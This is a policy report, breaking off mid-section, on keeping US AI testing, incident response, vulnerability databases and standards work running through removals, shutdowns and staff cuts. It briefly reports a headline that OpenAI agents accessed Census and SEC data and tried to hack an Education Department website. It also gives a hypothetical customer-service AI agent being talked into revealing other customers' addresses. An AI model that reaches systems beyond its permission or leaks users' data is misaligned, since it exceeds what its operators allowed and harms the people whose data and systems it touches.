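In *Myers v. United States* (1926), the Supreme Court struck down a law that required the Senate's consent before a president could remove a postmaster. It reasoned that the power to run the executive branch includes the power to dismiss the people in it. Nine years later, the Court made a large exception in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States*. President Franklin Roosevelt had dismissed a member of the FTC, whose founding law allows removal only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office".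 The Court upheld the restriction because it considered the FTC's work mostly judicial and legislative in character rather than executive.

That theory weakened over time. By 1988 the Court had said that the modern FTC looked executive, at least in part. Starting in 2010, the Court narrowed the exception case by case until it covered only expert commissions without substantial executive power. A separate exception covered certain junior officers.

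In March 2025 President Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic member of the FTC. The stated reason was that her service was "inconsistent with" the administration's priorities, according to NPR's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026). Slaughter won in the lower courts, which were bound by *Humphrey's Executor* (1935). On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled against her, 6–3, and overruled what remained of that decision.

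Chief Justice Roberts wrote that the Constitution gives executive power to the President alone, so anyone who uses it must answer to the President. An agency uses executive power when it "executes" a congressional mandate against private parties, for example by issuing binding rules, deciding cases or suing. Justice Sotomayor, dissenting, argued that the Constitution doesn't mention removal, that the founders disagreed about it, and that the ruling unsettled more than a century of practice.

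On the same day, however, the Court upheld the job protection of the Federal Reserve's governors in *Trump v. Cook*, citing the institution's "distinct historical tradition". *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* (Bomboy, 2026) describes the ruling as narrow and based on the administration's failure to let the governor, Lisa Cook, answer the charges against her. An AI regulator founded in 2027 would have little basis for claiming a similar historical tradition.

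Under the larger bills, an official who can license developers, write binding rules or block a model is using executive power against private parties. Congress can give that official a ten-year term, but it is fairly clear that the President could end it on the first day. The FBI director has had a ten-year term since 1976, and presidents have dismissed directors before it ended. A respectable argument for letting the President do so is that halting a product on which billions of dollars depend is a very large power, and voters can at least punish a president who misuses it.

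The director of the US centre is in a different position. Under H.R. 9363, the secretary would appoint the director, who would have no regulatory or enforcement power and so would probably be an "inferior officer" at most. The Court has twice, about a century apart, let Congress restrict the removal of some inferior officers, and *Slaughter* left open whether those rulings survive. The centre's lack of power is a legal advantage here, because an official who tests models, advises and publishes has a much better claim to protection than one who can punish companies, but H.R. 9363 does not protect the director from removal.

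Drafters could therefore have a politically accountable official decide whether to block a model, and have a separate testing office, whose head has some protection from removal, measure the model and publish the result. The President could overrule the testers but would find it harder to change their findings unnoticed. A court might still strike down the protection, but little would be lost if the bill stated that the rest of the law survives without it.

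The Congressional Research Service lists other options that *Slaughter* leaves to Congress. Senators could insist on confirming the agency's head, though that would probably lengthen vacancies. Congress could also require, for example, a quorum or a supermajority vote before an agency acts. Such requirements would prevent one party from acting alone, but they would also create a way to stop the agency from acting at all.

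### A board without a quorum

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board reviews whether federal counterterrorism programmes respect people's rights. It has five seats, no more than three of which can go to one party, and its statute requires a quorum of three to make decisions. In January 2025, the White House asked the board's three Democrats to resign and dismissed them when they refused, leaving one Republican member.

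Congress hadn't repealed the board's statute, and the board still had a budget, an office and staff, who could finish existing work and advise agencies. But it could no longer adopt reports or open new investigations in its own name. Two of the dismissed members sued, and a federal judge ruled in May 2025 that their removal was unlawful. An appeals court suspended that ruling within weeks, and the board remained without a quorum.

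A president can disable a board almost as well by leaving its seats empty as by dismissing its members. When Congress rebuilt the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board as an independent agency in 2007, the new seats stayed empty until the Senate confirmed four members in August 2012. The board lost its quorum again from early 2017 until October 2018, mostly because members left and nobody replaced them.

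An AI testing commission with the same rules would be easy to stop. If every evaluation report needed a vote, losing three members would end publication even if all the engineers stayed. The FTC avoids this problem because its own rules count a quorum from the commissioners in office, so it kept working after losing its Democrats. But this means a board designed to include both parties can end up acting with only one.

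A safer design would keep routine work away from the board. The statute could assign testing, incident response and the publication of results to a career director, and leave members to vote on budgets and long-term policy. Assigning this work by statute is better than letting the board delegate it. In *New Process Steel v. NLRB* (2010), the Supreme Court held that two members of the National Labor Relations Board, who had decided nearly 600 cases under powers delegated by a fuller board, did not have the authority to do so.

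### Which agencies survive

Political scientists used to think government agencies were close to immortal. Herbert Kaufman's *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976) found that of 175 federal organisations that existed in 1923, 148 still existed in 1973, a survival rate of about 85%. But this comparison leaves out every agency created after 1923 and abolished before 1973.

In *The Politics of Agency Termination* (2002), the political scientist David Lewis found that 62% of the federal agencies created between 1946 and 1997 had ended. Political turnover was one of the main causes. Agencies were at greater risk once people who had opposed them, or had no part in creating them, came to power.

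An agency's origin affects how much protection it starts with. In *Agencies by Presidential Design* (2002), Howell and Lewis examined 425 agencies created between 1946 and 1995. They found that agencies set up by presidents and their officials were significantly less insulated from presidential control than those created by Congress. Insulation comes from features such as a location outside the cabinet departments, leadership by a commission, fixed terms and rules about who may serve. In *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design* (2004), Lewis found that insulated agencies also lasted longer.

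By these standards, the US centre began with poor odds. An executive decision created it, it sits two levels down in a cabinet department, and control of the White House changed when it was fourteen months old. H.R. 9363 would establish the centre in law but leave it inside NIST. Transformer reports that the bill calls for a study of moving it elsewhere, but the committee's text only permits the secretary to conduct one.

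The research does not prove that these protections make agencies last, because Congress tends to insulate agencies that already have strong support, and those agencies might have lasted anyway. The data also stop in 1997, when a for-cause removal rule still meant something, so some of the features that protected agencies then would protect them less now. The results also depend on what researchers count as the end of an agency. The US centre received a new name and new instructions in June 2025, so it could be counted either as a single surviving office or as one that has already ended once. Survival also doesn't show that an agency is functioning, since the privacy board would have counted as surviving throughout 2025.

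### Would an early law fix a weak office in place?

Some supporters of stronger oversight worry that H.R. 9363 would do more harm than good. Congress rarely returns to a subject quickly, and members who have voted to establish an AI security centre can tell voters they have dealt with AI security. The law would then define the centre as an office that tests with permission, publishes at its own discretion and regulates nobody. Amending a statute that companies have adapted to is harder than debating a new one.

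The confidentiality clause is the best evidence for this view. It would bar every federal, state and local government from regulating an activity using what a developer tells the centre about it. If a company told the centre that a model's safeguards had failed, a state regulator could not act on that information and would have to learn of the failure some other way. Any later bill giving the centre a role in enforcement would first have to undo this restriction, and developers would lobby hard to keep it.

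The privacy board is a partial counterexample, because its weak original statute gave reformers an institution to repair and a visible failure to point to. Congress created the board in 2004 as a weak body inside the President's office. In 2007 the White House made more than 200 changes to the board's first annual report, and one of its members, Lanny Davis, resigned over the interference. Within months Congress had passed a law making the board an independent agency. The repair took longer to have any effect, because the new board had no members for more than four years.

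Waiting to pass a law also carries risks, because without one, each new secretary or President could abolish the centre. The centre already has no power to compel anyone, so a law that doesn't grant that power would take little away from it. The five-year expiry also eases worries about permanence, since Congress would have to take up the subject again by 2031 or let the office lose its legal basis.

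Codifying the centre now seems better than waiting for an ideal regulator, provided Congress narrows the confidentiality clause first. The other useful changes are small. The director could report to Congress as well as the White House, and publish each evaluation after a fixed delay, with security redactions. The secretary's 90-day deadline for filling the first vacancy could apply to every vacancy. A one-sentence provision could let urgent evaluations continue during a funding lapse. None of these changes would turn the centre into a regulator or require the $100 million that members could not agree on in June.

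H.R. 9363 will die if it is not enacted before the current two-year Congress ends on 3 January 2027. The quickest route would be to attach it to a larger bill that has to pass. Congress did this in 2021 with the AI law that H.R. 9363 would amend, making it part of that year's defence act. Otherwise, supporters will have to reintroduce the bill in a Congress that Hashim and colleagues expect Democrats to control, alongside bills that would give a new regulator far more power.

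## Keeping incident response and vulnerability records running

Even a well-protected US centre would handle only a small part of incident response. Software companies, CISA, a nonprofit contractor and another part of NIST do most of the work on security flaws, and an interruption at one of them can delay the others. They built this system for ordinary software over more than 25 years. AI incidents now pass through parts of it, but at some stages no public body is clearly responsible.

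### From a report to a record

Suppose a researcher finds that a popular file-sharing program lets strangers read private files, and reports this to the company that makes it. The company decides how urgent the report is (triage) and reproduces the flaw to confirm it is real (verification). If other companies use the same faulty code, a coordinator such as CISA tries to get them all to release their fixes together, because attackers can study the first fix to find the flaw in the other products. Users receive a warning, and the flaw gets a number in a public catalogue so that a hospital's security software, for example, can check whether the hospital runs the faulty version.

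| Step | Software flaw | AI incident | If nobody does it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report | Researchers and users tell the maker or CISA | Researchers and users tell the developer, which may tell the US centre or CISA | The report sits unread |
| Triage | The maker; CISA, if many companies share the flaw | Mostly the developer | Urgent reports wait behind trivial ones |
| Verification | The maker, often with the person who found the flaw | The developer; the US centre, if the developer gives it access | Officials have to trust the developer or risk acting on a false alarm |
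| Warning | The maker and CISA | The developer; CISA, if networks are in danger | Users stay exposed |
| Coordinated repair | Makers write fixes; CISA coordinates them | The developer changes the model or its safeguards | Companies fix the problem at different times, or never |
| Record | The CVE list and the National Vulnerability Database | No federal record, though some states and private groups collect reports | Nobody can tell whether a failure is new |

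An AI incident is usually harder to verify than a software vulnerability. A model can answer the same question differently each time, so an outsider may need the exact version and the developer's logs to reproduce what happened. Repair can be easier, because a developer that runs a model on its own servers can change it for every user in an afternoon, while a software fix works only once each customer installs it. Models with downloadable weights lack this advantage. If the government's responders are absent, an AI developer can often still repair its own product, but nobody independent can confirm that the repair worked or warn other developers whose models have the same weakness.

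CISA can also order repairs on federal networks. In June 2026 it told civilian agencies to fix the most dangerous flaws in as little as three days, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026). Private companies don't have to obey such orders.

### The night the CVE contract nearly ran out

The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list gives each publicly known software flaw one number. CVE-2024-43573, for example, is a flaw in Windows. Security tools around the world use these numbers to identify flaws consistently. MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the federal government, runs the list under a contract with CISA's parent department. MITRE has authorised hundreds of other organisations to assign numbers. Many of these organisations are software companies that number flaws in their own products.

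On 15 April 2025, MITRE vice president Yosry Barsoum warned in a letter that the contract to maintain the vulnerability database would expire the next day. Old records would have stayed online, but MITRE would have stopped adding new ones, according to Krebs on Security's *Funding Expires for Key Cyber Vulnerability Database* (2025). That night CISA used an option in the contract, a previously agreed extension that the government could trigger on its own. The extension paid for another eleven months, as Government Technology reported, and the database continued without interruption.

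CISA denied that money had been the problem. In the *Statement from Matt Hartman on the CVE Program*, the agency's acting cybersecurity chief blamed "a contract administration issue". The overnight contract extension supports this, since CISA could hardly have granted it without the money. But Hartman didn't explain why the agency had waited until the last night. Pete Allor, a CVE board member, partly explained the delay in CSO Online's *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis* (2026), saying the programme used to compete with other projects for whatever was left over in CISA's budget. A programme with such low priority could plausibly come within a day of closing even though the agency could afford it.

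The near-lapse happened while Congress was funding CISA normally. A reserve like the one that would help the US centre through a shutdown would not have prevented it, because someone still had to notice the expiry date and sign the extension.

### Three kinds of backup

The scare led to several alternatives within weeks. Allor and other long-serving board members announced the CVE Foundation, a nonprofit that would make the list less dependent on one government. They had prepared beforehand, so they could launch it the day after MITRE's warning. The CVE Foundation (2025) met CISA on 24 April and called the talks "positive and encouraging".

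VulnCheck, a company that sells information about software flaws, reserved blocks of CVE numbers so that it could keep assigning them if MITRE stopped. This was an easy and sensible precaution, but the numbers would eventually have run out, and somebody would still have needed to publish a common list and settle disputes about duplicates.

The European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, opened its own vulnerability database in May 2025. A 2022 EU law already required one, so the scare over US funding for the CVE programme probably did more to add urgency than to start the project. ENISA still takes part in the CVE programme. According to an anonymous source quoted by CSO Online, some Europeans don't want to send technical data directly to a system funded by the US government, and officials have discussed changing EU law to refer to ENISA's numbers instead.

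A second vulnerability database is useful if the first one fails, but a second numbering system creates extra work and risk even when both databases are running. Every security team needs a reliable way to match the American and European numbers for the same flaw, and a mistake can leave a machine unpatched. It is probably safest to have several organisations that can publish the same list under the same numbers. CVE already shares part of this work, since 453 organisations could assign numbers by April 2025. Its weak point was that they all used one list, which was run under a single contract.

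By early 2026, CISA and MITRE had renegotiated that contract. According to the minutes of a January board meeting, there would be "no funding cliff in March", when the eleven months would end. Allor understood that CISA would now fund the programme before dividing up the rest of its budget. With a funding lapse less likely, the CVE Foundation began to reconsider its role.

Outsiders can't check how reliable the new arrangement is. CSO Online reported that MITRE had refused a board member's repeated requests to see the contract and that a freedom of information request had gone unanswered. The 24-member board mainly gives advice, and MITRE makes the final decisions. If the contract has another awkward end date, the people who need to prepare for it may not find out until MITRE sends another letter.

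Congress could make the programme more secure. DiMolfetta reported in June that lawmakers planned to write CISA's role into the annual defence bill (DiMolfetta 2026, *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA’s role in cyber vulnerability program*). By August, officials were warning that rigid rules could make it harder for the programme to adapt (DiMolfetta 2026, *A key cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress*). Security and flexibility are both reasonable concerns, and a short law could address them by requiring CISA to fund a public list and to give a year's notice before ending the contract, while letting the programme decide the format of the records.

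### A database that stayed open and fell behind

A CVE record may contain little more than a number and a short description. Analysts at NIST's National Vulnerability Database then "enrich" it by adding a severity score and identifying the affected products in a form software can read. A company with thousands of computers depends on this information to decide which flaws to fix first.

In February 2024, NIST sharply reduced its processing of vulnerability records, and a backlog built up. NIST hired a contractor and expected to clear the backlog by the end of September, but did not. By March 2025, it was processing records about as fast as before the slowdown. But submissions had risen by 32% in 2024, so the backlog was still growing.

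The database stays open in a shutdown because Commerce has long treated it as excepted work, but that status did not address its growing workload. Submissions to the database rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025 (Starks, 2026, *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program*). A team that could just keep up in 2020 would have covered little more than a quarter of the 2025 total.

AI has added to the increase by helping people find flaws faster. By mid-September 2026, the CVE programme had published more than 67,000 records for the year, or about 260 a day. At that rate, a 43-day interruption to the list would leave roughly 11,000 flaws without a shared number, and somebody would have to clear that backlog while new flaws kept arriving.

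NIST now enriches only some of the flaws it receives. In Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026), Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that share information about attacks, blamed this change on lower federal "staffing and dollars". Submissions also grew fast, so that is probably only part of the explanation. Choosing the most important flaws is sensible when analysts can't get through all of them, but it leaves other organisations to enrich the rest, and small ones may not have anyone who can.

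Better records from the companies that report flaws could help. CISA published a plan for this in September 2026, covering data quality, governance and wider participation. Tom Alrich, who leads a volunteer project on software identifiers, told Starks that the plan ignores the main problem, which is that a growing share of new records lack a machine-readable name for the affected software. Caitlin Condon of VulnCheck pointed out that CISA could already measure many of its proposed signs of success but doesn't publish the figures. In August, NIST asked the public for ideas on modernising its database (Edwards 2026, *NIST Seeks Input on National Vulnerability Database Modernization*).

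### What ended on 30 September 2025

Three supports for incident response lapsed on the same night: annual funding for CISA and most other agencies, a law that protected companies when they shared information about cyberattacks, and CISA's funding agreement with the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center (MS-ISAC), which warns state and local governments about attacks.

In March 2025, CISA cut about $10 million from MS-ISAC and a related centre for election offices. MS-ISAC kept issuing warnings without federal money by charging its members. But small towns that can't afford the fee may need the help most, because they are unlikely to have their own security staff.

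The expired law was the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which shares the initials CISA with the agency. It lets companies exchange information about threats with the government and each other, provided they remove personal details. In return, it protects them from antitrust claims and some lawsuits and exempts what they share from public disclosure laws (Congressional Research Service, *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015*, 2026). Homeland Security also runs a system that passes warning signs of an attack, such as a malicious web address, directly between members' computers. Officials started building the system under other laws, so it could probably keep running without this one, but companies might contribute less.

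The protections lapsed from 1 October to 12 November 2025, when the law that ended the shutdown restored them until 30 January 2026. They lapsed again from 31 January to 3 February. The next extension lasted until 30 September 2026, and the current stopgap extended them to 11 December. Another funding lapse could therefore leave companies without legal protection just as CISA sends staff home.

Congress can repair a gap in legal protection more completely than a gap in testing. *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*, by the law firm Wiley, describes the February extension as retroactive to the original expiry. But a company that found an attack in October 2025 had to decide then whether to share what it knew, and its lawyers couldn't promise that Congress would protect the company retroactively four months later.

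There is little sign that the first lapse stopped much sharing. Errol Weiss, security chief of a healthcare information-sharing group, said it had almost no effect on the group's members, according to Paubox's *CISA gets temporary extension through January*. Daniel told Roll Call that he hadn't seen "too much change" either. But both work for groups that exist to share such information, so the groups' members already had a way to do it. Daniel suspected that the uncertainty had discouraged newcomers from starting, which established groups would find hard to see.

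Business groups are much more worried. In November, 35 of them asked Congress for a ten-year renewal, arguing that AI lets attackers find and use software flaws "at machine speed" (Starks 2026, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*). The House put a ten-year renewal in its version of the annual defence bill, but the Senate version has none. Senior cyber officials in the Trump administration also want a straightforward extension. Rand Paul, the Republican who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, has blocked one because he wants it to include limits on officials who press social media companies to restrict speech.

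This stalemate shows the risk of expiry dates like the five-year one in H.R. 9363. The 2015 law had a similar clause and support from both parties, yet one committee chair held up its long-term renewal for more than a year over a different issue. Congress could instead require a review on a fixed date and keep the law's protection in place if members fail to agree.

Renewing the 2015 law unchanged would still leave a gap for AI. The law doesn't specifically mention AI and covers only information about cyber threats. A developer could probably rely on it when sharing information about a model that helped someone break into a company, but probably not about one that gave a user dangerous advice about a pathogen. In November the Government Accountability Office relayed experts' concern that uncertainty over liability makes companies reluctant to share information about AI tools, and listed long-term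 protection among 16 options for Congress.

A US law, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022, will also make some reporting compulsory for organisations such as hospitals and power companies, but most of its requirements depend on a detailed rule from CISA. CISA missed the October 2025 deadline for that rule, and the White House has been reviewing it since 1 October 2026, Bureaucracy Times reported. Until the rule takes effect, the government relies mainly on companies choosing to report incidents.

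### CISA with a third fewer people

CISA lost more than 1,000 people, about a third of its workforce, to cuts, resignations and retirements during the second Trump administration, according to *Palantir exec nominated to lead CISA; lame-duck Senate vote is uncertain* (Matishak and Smalley, 2026). In June 2026, Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin said the agency was "about half-staffed from what we need to be" and promised to refill about 600 jobs, which would replace at most 60% of the people who left.

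By September, about 250 new hires had passed their screening and were waiting for security clearances (Smalley 2026, *CISA head says agency must change quickly*). So CISA had found the money and the people but still couldn't put the new hires to work. It has also kept losing experienced managers. Lindsey Cerkovnik, who helped oversee its tracking of software flaws, announced in October that she was leaving after nearly six years (DiMolfetta 2026, *CISA vulnerability response chief departing agency after nearly six years*). Daniel said CISA now sends out fewer alerts.

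CISA has had no Senate-confirmed director since January 2025. Sean Plankey, the first nominee, withdrew in April 2026 after months waiting for a vote. Nick Andersen has led the agency as acting director since February. Unlike the director of the US centre, CISA's director needs Senate confirmation, so the Vacancies Act and its usual 210-day limit apply. Andersen reached that limit on 24 September but stayed in charge through what Matishak and Smalley call "a bureaucratic move". Sources had told Starks that the administration might change Andersen's title to "senior official performing the duties of" director.

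On 9 November President Trump nominated Michael LoSapio, the security chief of the software company Palantir, which restarted the time limit on Andersen's service. Ten days later, a Democratic and a Republican senator were planning to delay the nomination (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Wyden, Tillis plan holds on Trump's CISA nominee after Jan. 6 remarks*). If the Senate adjourns without voting, Trump will have to nominate LoSapio again in January, when Democrats take control of the chamber.

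The legal limit on acting directors has therefore not given CISA a confirmed director, though the lack of one may not have done the agency much harm. In *Could Nick Andersen's leadership outlast the clock on his acting role?* (Starks, 2026), a former Homeland Security official says morale has improved under Andersen, and the leaders of the House homeland security committee from both parties praise the acting director's work. Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank, argues that a confirmed director would still be better at winning arguments with other agencies and the White House. A good acting director can apparently keep the analysts working, but may find it harder to get them more money or authority.

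### Who was told about the broken cryptography

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* said that they had told the US government first and that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. The companies did not name the algorithms or publish their methods.

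The government had begun to act before the announcement. On 2 December the NSA urged operators of the most sensitive US networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to newer cryptography. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (The Record, 2026) reports that the United States also briefed Britain's cybersecurity agency, which confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and affected algorithms in use. Without that confirmation, the public would have had only the claims of two companies about their own unreleased products.

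The early steps seem to have worked well in this case. The companies told officials before the public, a second government checked the finding, and operators of sensitive networks received a warning. But the process began when two developers chose to share what they had found. In September, Nextgov reported a more worrying case under the headline "OpenAI agents accessed Census, SEC data and tried to hack Education website", and OpenAI's own account seems to have been important there too. An office that learns about incidents mainly from developers needs to be open to receive their reports, and it needs some way to find the incidents they miss.

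Repairing the cryptography will take much longer than announcing the problem. Anthropic and OpenAI, which are wealthy and have excellent engineers, moved their own switch to the newer American standards forward to the first half of 2027. Hospitals and local governments will need more help, which would normally come from CISA. They can start now because NIST published the first of those standards in 2024, before anyone knew how urgent the switch would be.

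A short funding lapse would probably do more harm to repairs than to warnings. Repairs involve months of answering questions, testing products and finding forgotten systems, and little of that would count as excepted work.

### A federal record of AI flaws

H.R. 9333, the AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act, would start to fill the last gap in the table, the missing federal record of AI failures. Representative Deborah Ross, a Democrat, introduced the bill in June 2026 with one Republican and one Democratic co-sponsor. The House Science Committee approved it 29–0, the same vote as for the bill on the US centre.

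The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9333* (2026) would have NIST run a programme for voluntary reports of AI flaws, in consultation with CISA. NIST would bring companies, researchers and civil society groups together to agree on definitions, ways to rank severity and rules for public disclosure. It would also have to create a national database or adapt an existing one.

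The bill defines a flaw as conditions or behaviour that let an AI system violate a policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. The policy can be implicit, and a flaw need not involve actual harm or any intent to harm. This breadth is useful because a researcher who found that an AI customer service agent could be talked into revealing other customers' addresses could report it before a criminal tried it. The definition would also bring in a large number of reports, since people will disagree about what an unwritten policy requires.

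The bill does less about incidents that have already happened. It would only require NIST to gather people to "consider" a process for tracking them and to assess whether it would be worth the cost. The bill gives NIST three years to report to Congress on this work but sets no earlier deadline for opening the database. It doesn't require anyone to triage reports within a set time, warn users or fix anything.

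An earlier bill from Ross and two colleagues would have added AI systems to the National Vulnerability Database, according to CyberScoop (2024). It cleared the same committee in September 2024 but never became law. The new version lets NIST build a separate system, and the backlog is a good reason to do so. Otherwise, the analysts who already handle tens of thousands of ordinary software flaws would also have to handle AI reports, many of which would need different expertise.

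H.R. 9333 also lets NIST hand the database to a university or research institution, which could keep accepting reports while NIST was closed. But if that institution depended on a single federal agreement with a fixed end date, it would have the same weakness the CVE list had in April 2025. NIST could avoid this by funding the institution for several years at once, giving a second institution a current copy of the records, and publishing the date the funding ends.

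The bill provides no funding, so NIST would have to take staff from other work, such as the vulnerability database that is already behind. It also gives no legal protection to people who submit reports, so a developer's lawyers may advise it to report only flaws that it has fixed or that outsiders have already found. The reports could still help researchers see which problems recur, but they would be a poor guide to how often AI systems fail, because a month with few reports might only mean that companies had stopped submitting them.

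## Who keeps writing AI standards when a government agency stops

Before NIST could run the AI flaw database in H.R. 9333, companies and researchers would have to agree on what counts as a flaw and how to rank its severity. A technical standard is a published agreement of this kind, for example on how to test a model or manage its risks. Private and international committees write most formal AI standards and can keep meeting without money from Congress. But NIST's staff take part in many of these committees, so a shutdown removes experts from them who have no product to sell.

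### From a proposal to a published standard

SC 42 is the main international committee for AI standards. Two private organisations in Geneva, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), run it jointly. By July 2026 the committee had published 44 standards and was developing 48 more, according to Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg.

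The members of SC 42 are national standards bodies, and each country has one vote. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI), a private nonprofit, holds the US seat. NIST has no vote of its own, but it takes part in INCITS/AI, the committee that works out the US position.

A standard starts as a proposal. If enough countries support it and offer experts, a working group writes a draft, and the committee circulates it for comment until its members broadly agree. National bodies then vote and comment on a Draft International Standard. If the text needs technical changes, they usually hold a final yes-or-no vote on a revised version before ISO and IEC publish it. The process often takes about three years.

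NIST also publishes its own guidance, such as the AI Risk Management Framework, and decides the final text without an international vote. This is usually faster, and the result is free to read, but a president can order NIST, unlike ISO, to rewrite its work.

Industry consortia can also write standards. Evans and Leaman (2026) write in *Bolstering American Leadership in Standards*, a NIST slide deck, that these groups often focus on fast-moving technologies and open-source software. Companies and individuals can join them without going through a national delegation.

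### Who pays for the work

Congress pays for most of NIST's standards work through annual appropriations. ISO and IEC rely mainly on membership fees and sales of standards, while employers pay the salaries and travel of the experts who write them. CEN and CENELEC, the two European organisations writing standards for the EU's AI Act, are funded in much the same way but also receive some EU money.

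| | NIST guidance | ISO and IEC standards | CEN and CENELEC standards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main source of money | Annual appropriations | Membership fees and sales | Membership fees, with some EU funding |
| Who pays the experts | The US government | Their employers | Their employers; EU grants help some civil society groups |
| Effect of a US shutdown | Most drafting stops | Work continues without most federal experts | Very little |
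| Effect of a US travel ban | Fewer workshops, but drafting continues | Federal experts join online or miss the meeting | Very little |

A published standard stays usable while its authors are away. During a shutdown, a company can still follow a testing standard from 2023, but it can't have a new model tested by a laboratory whose staff aren't working.

Private funding is also vulnerable. In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice found an overriding public interest in disclosing standards that form part of EU law. People should be able to read rules that affect them, but free access could reduce the sales income that helps fund national standards bodies. Governments might then have to make up the difference, which would make the committees more dependent on public budgets.

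The European Union also pays much of the cost of taking part for groups that companies don't fund. The European Commission told an inquiry by the EU's ombudsman that annual grants averaged €1.37 million for consumer representatives, €833,000 for environmental groups, €366,000 for trade unions and €1.65 million for small businesses. These sums cover all their standards work, not only AI. If the grants stopped, the committees could keep meeting, but consumer and labour representatives would probably leave before the large companies did.

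### Missed meetings and slow drafts

The 2025 shutdown paused NIST's work on AI standards, according to Amadou Kilkenny Diaw, a lawyer quoted in Fierce Network's *AI standards, IP, cybersecurity at risk as US government shutdown drags on*. Biometric Update reported that NIST also took its biometric evaluations offline. NIST's laboratory accreditation programme was better placed because its funding comes from outside the annual appropriation.

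Other agencies provide clearer examples of missed meetings. In October 2025, many experts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention missed a major infectious disease conference in Atlanta, the agency's home city. AM 920 The Answer's *Government shutdown means many CDC experts are skipping a pivotal meeting* reported that federal scientists had to postpone conference appearances unless the funding came from outside annual budgets.

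Travel restrictions can keep experts from attending meetings even when their agency is open. In March 2025, National Science Foundation staff skipped an Arctic research meeting in Colorado to comply with an executive order that banned conference travel without permission, according to CPR News' *‘A real loss’: Boulder hosts Arctic research meeting* (2025).

No published account seems to describe NIST's AI staff missing a particular standards meeting in 2025 or 2026. Some staff probably did miss meetings during the shutdown, since furloughed employees could not legally work, even by video. The Department of Commerce reported that NIST sent detailed comments to INCITS/AI on 18 drafts and project proposals in fiscal 2025. At that rate, NIST would fail to comment on about two during a 43-day absence. The United States could still vote on those texts, but without NIST's advice.

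The evidence that drafts have slipped is also indirect. NIST has been preparing "zero drafts", early versions of standards that it writes with public input and then offers to a formal committee. It published an outline on testing AI systems in July 2025 and a longer one on documenting models and datasets in September. In late March 2026, it still listed the full texts as a next step. The shutdown took up six weeks of that period, but NIST's staff losses or slow drafting could also explain why the texts were still pending.

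The revision of NIST's Risk Management Framework has also moved slowly. NIST still listed the new version as future work eight months after the AI Action Plan called for it. Political leaders need an agency's staff to carry out new instructions.

If funding lapses on 11 December, the public could probably still comment on NIST's draft about AI uplift by the February deadline. But NIST's staff would have less time to read the comments before starting the next version, and might have to postpone meetings with the people who sent them.

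### What NIST kept producing in 2026

NIST kept publishing AI guidance after the shutdown and started at least two new programmes. The US centre produced much of the guidance, and a different unit launched the new evaluation programme.

| Work | Unit | Progress in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance on automated evaluations | US centre | Draft published; comments due by 31 March |
| Reports on evaluation statistics and on monitoring AI after release | US centre | Published |
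| Agent standards initiative | US centre leads the related security work | Launched; security guidelines still to come in March |
| Zero drafts | Probably the Information Technology Laboratory | Outlines published; full texts still to come in March |
| AI Technology Evaluation | Technology Test and Evaluation Division | Launched in July |

NIST says the agent initiative aims to make AI agents secure and able to work with other systems. The centre's contributions include a request for information on agent security and a workshop on classifying the tools agents use. The Information Technology Laboratory, NIST's main computing division, also gave a public webinar on measuring how agents behave. The initiative therefore doesn't depend entirely on the centre, though the centre's agent specialists would be hard to replace.

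The AI Technology Evaluation lets developers test their models on data they have not seen. The first tests cover image analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety (Bennet, 2026, *NIST Launches New Testbed Program to Evaluate AI Model Performance*). NIST planned to accept very few outside models and tests at first while it worked out its procedures.

NIST's AI programme on reading scientific images began a week after the Commerce Department confirmed that the centre's director was resigning, which suggests that trouble at the centre did not stop AI work elsewhere in NIST. But the programme could not replace the centre's testing, because its work is very different from checking whether a model can help someone build a weapon.

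The rest of NIST has faced cuts. By early 2026 the agency had lost more than 700 positions since President Trump returned to office, according to CyberScoop's *NIST officials detail impact of staff cuts on encryption and other priorities* (2026). The Information Technology Laboratory had 289 people after losing about 89 in a year, nearly a quarter of its staff. Its director, Kevin Stine, said the limits were forcing it to focus on fewer priorities. AI is one of the administration's priorities, so AI standards may have suffered less than other work.

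The effects of cuts can be hard to see, as in the laboratory's encryption programme. With its Canadian partner, NIST checks that commercial products implement approved cryptography correctly. The last 30 checks took an average of 348 days each, but the backlog had fallen from nearly two years in 2020 to about six months. Programme manager David Hawes said this happened "in spite of the loss" of staff. The queue matters more now because the weaknesses announced on 5 December have made the switch to newer cryptography more urgent.

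Work outside the US centre therefore looks steadier when the problem is political. There are no reports that the laboratory changed leaders three times in four months or that officials ordered it to stop publishing. Work outside the centre has no clear advantage in a funding lapse, however, because the 2025 plan let the centre continue some work but stopped most other NIST research.

### Europe's late standards

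The committee writing standards for the EU's AI Act is more than a year late, even though no shutdown interrupted its work. CEN and CENELEC formed the committee, JTC 21, in 2021. The Commission first asked for the standards in 2023 and wanted them by August 2025, a year before most rules for high-risk AI systems were due to apply. High-risk systems are those used in areas such as hiring and education, where mistakes can seriously harm people.

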